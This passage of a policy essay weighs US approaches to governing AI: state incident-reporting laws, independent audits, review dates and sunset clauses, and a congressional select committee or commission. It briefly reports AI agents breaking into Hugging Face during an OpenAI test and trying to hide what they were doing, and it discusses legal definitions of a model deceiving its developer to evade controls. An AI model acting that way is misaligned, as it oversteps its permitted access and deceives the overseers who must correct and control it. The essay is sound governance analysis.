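States have moved faster than Congress on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

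Incident reports shorten the lag between AI capability and officials' beliefs about it, because officials learn of failures they would otherwise hear about late or never. The reports depend little on forecasts, since companies report what has already happened. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company discovers the incident, so no deadline would have shortened the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to notice the July break-in at Hugging Face.

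Legislators must also define an incident in advance, and they can get this wrong. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury, which the break-in apparently did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing during a test, though OpenAI had not designed the test to make them escape. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether SB 53 covered the break-in, which was one of the most alarming incidents of the year.

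There is still little evidence that AI incident reporting works. California's law is less than a year old, and the other two have not started. Aviation's record is somewhat encouraging. Airlines must report accidents, pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976, and flying has become much safer, though aircraft and training improved over the same period. Reports must be comparable to be useful, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that three disclosures from the summer of 2026 varied widely in detail and rigour.

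The evidence on audits is better, and comes from a pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Working with the state's environmental regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose some factories to receive an assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that these auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit, and that the factories reduced their emissions. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the Illinois audits may reveal much less than they could.

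Confidentiality is a further obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to its internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. Readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Government auditors could review such evidence without publishing it, but legislators would then have to trust the auditors.

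### Review dates

In December 2024, the bipartisan House task force on AI concluded that it was unreasonable to expect Congress to pass a law that year that would be its "last word on AI policy", according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The task force expected policy to adapt as AI advanced. Legislators can provide for this by setting a date by which officials must review a law, or by adding a sunset clause, which ends the law unless they renew it. Either can shorten the response lag and limit the harm from an early mistake.

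If legislators will tolerate growth in task length by a factor of *k* between reviews, the reviews can be at most *d* × log₂ *k* months apart, where *d* is the doubling time in months. For fourfold growth, that means a review every 14 months if task length doubles every seven months, but about every seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, task length would grow roughly a hundredfold during a two-year Congress. SB 53 requires California's technology department to reconsider the law's main definitions every year, which comes closer to the necessary pace than leaving the matter to the legislature, although the department can only recommend changes.

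A sunset clause can push legislators to revise a law, but it can also let the law lapse if they disagree. Both have happened with American surveillance law. In 2015 the approaching expiry of several Patriot Act powers pushed Congress to pass the USA Freedom Act, which stopped the government's bulk collection of phone records. The same powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on new terms. An AI law with a sunset clause could likewise lapse when it was most needed, and companies that expected this might delay spending on compliance. A mandatory review without automatic expiry avoids both problems, but officials can ignore its findings.

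### A select committee or a commission

Support for a special committee on AI grew in late 2026. In September Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee because AI was moving faster than Congress could (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the committee to help the Senate "keep pace" and asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing them. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes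 a committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, chiefly to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

A select committee on AI would mainly help policymakers' beliefs catch up with AI sooner. Its members and permanent staff would have time to follow AI closely, which few members of ordinary committees can do. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party offers modest evidence for this, since its members questioned witnesses about automated AI research at a June 2025 hearing. But knowledge might not spread beyond the committee. One senior House Democrat supported a select committee so that the member's own staff would not have to learn the subject.

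A select committee shortens the response lag only if it can get a bill to a vote. From 2007 to 2011 the House had a select committee on climate change that held dozens of hearings but had no power to advance legislation, and the main climate bill came from a standing committee. A select committee on AI could be limited in the same way, since existing committees will want to keep their authority.

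Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, would prefer a commission of legislators, former officials, companies and outside experts. She would give it six months to produce a first report on the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and foreign alliances. One precedent is a private task force on intelligence sharing that the Markle Foundation, which Baird led at the time, convened after the attacks of September 2001. Agencies began adopting its proposals before the official 9/11 Commission had finished its work. At the latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in the six months an AI commission spent on its first report. A commission can look into a subject that divides the standing committees, but Congress would still have to enact its recommendations.

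In 2011 Congress gave much stronger powers to a joint select committee it created to reduce the federal deficit. The committee had six members from each party, a November deadline and a guarantee that both chambers would vote on its plan without amendments. Its members had plenty of budget analysis and were not limited by committee boundaries. They still failed to agree, because Republicans opposed higher taxes and Democrats would not accept large benefit cuts without them.
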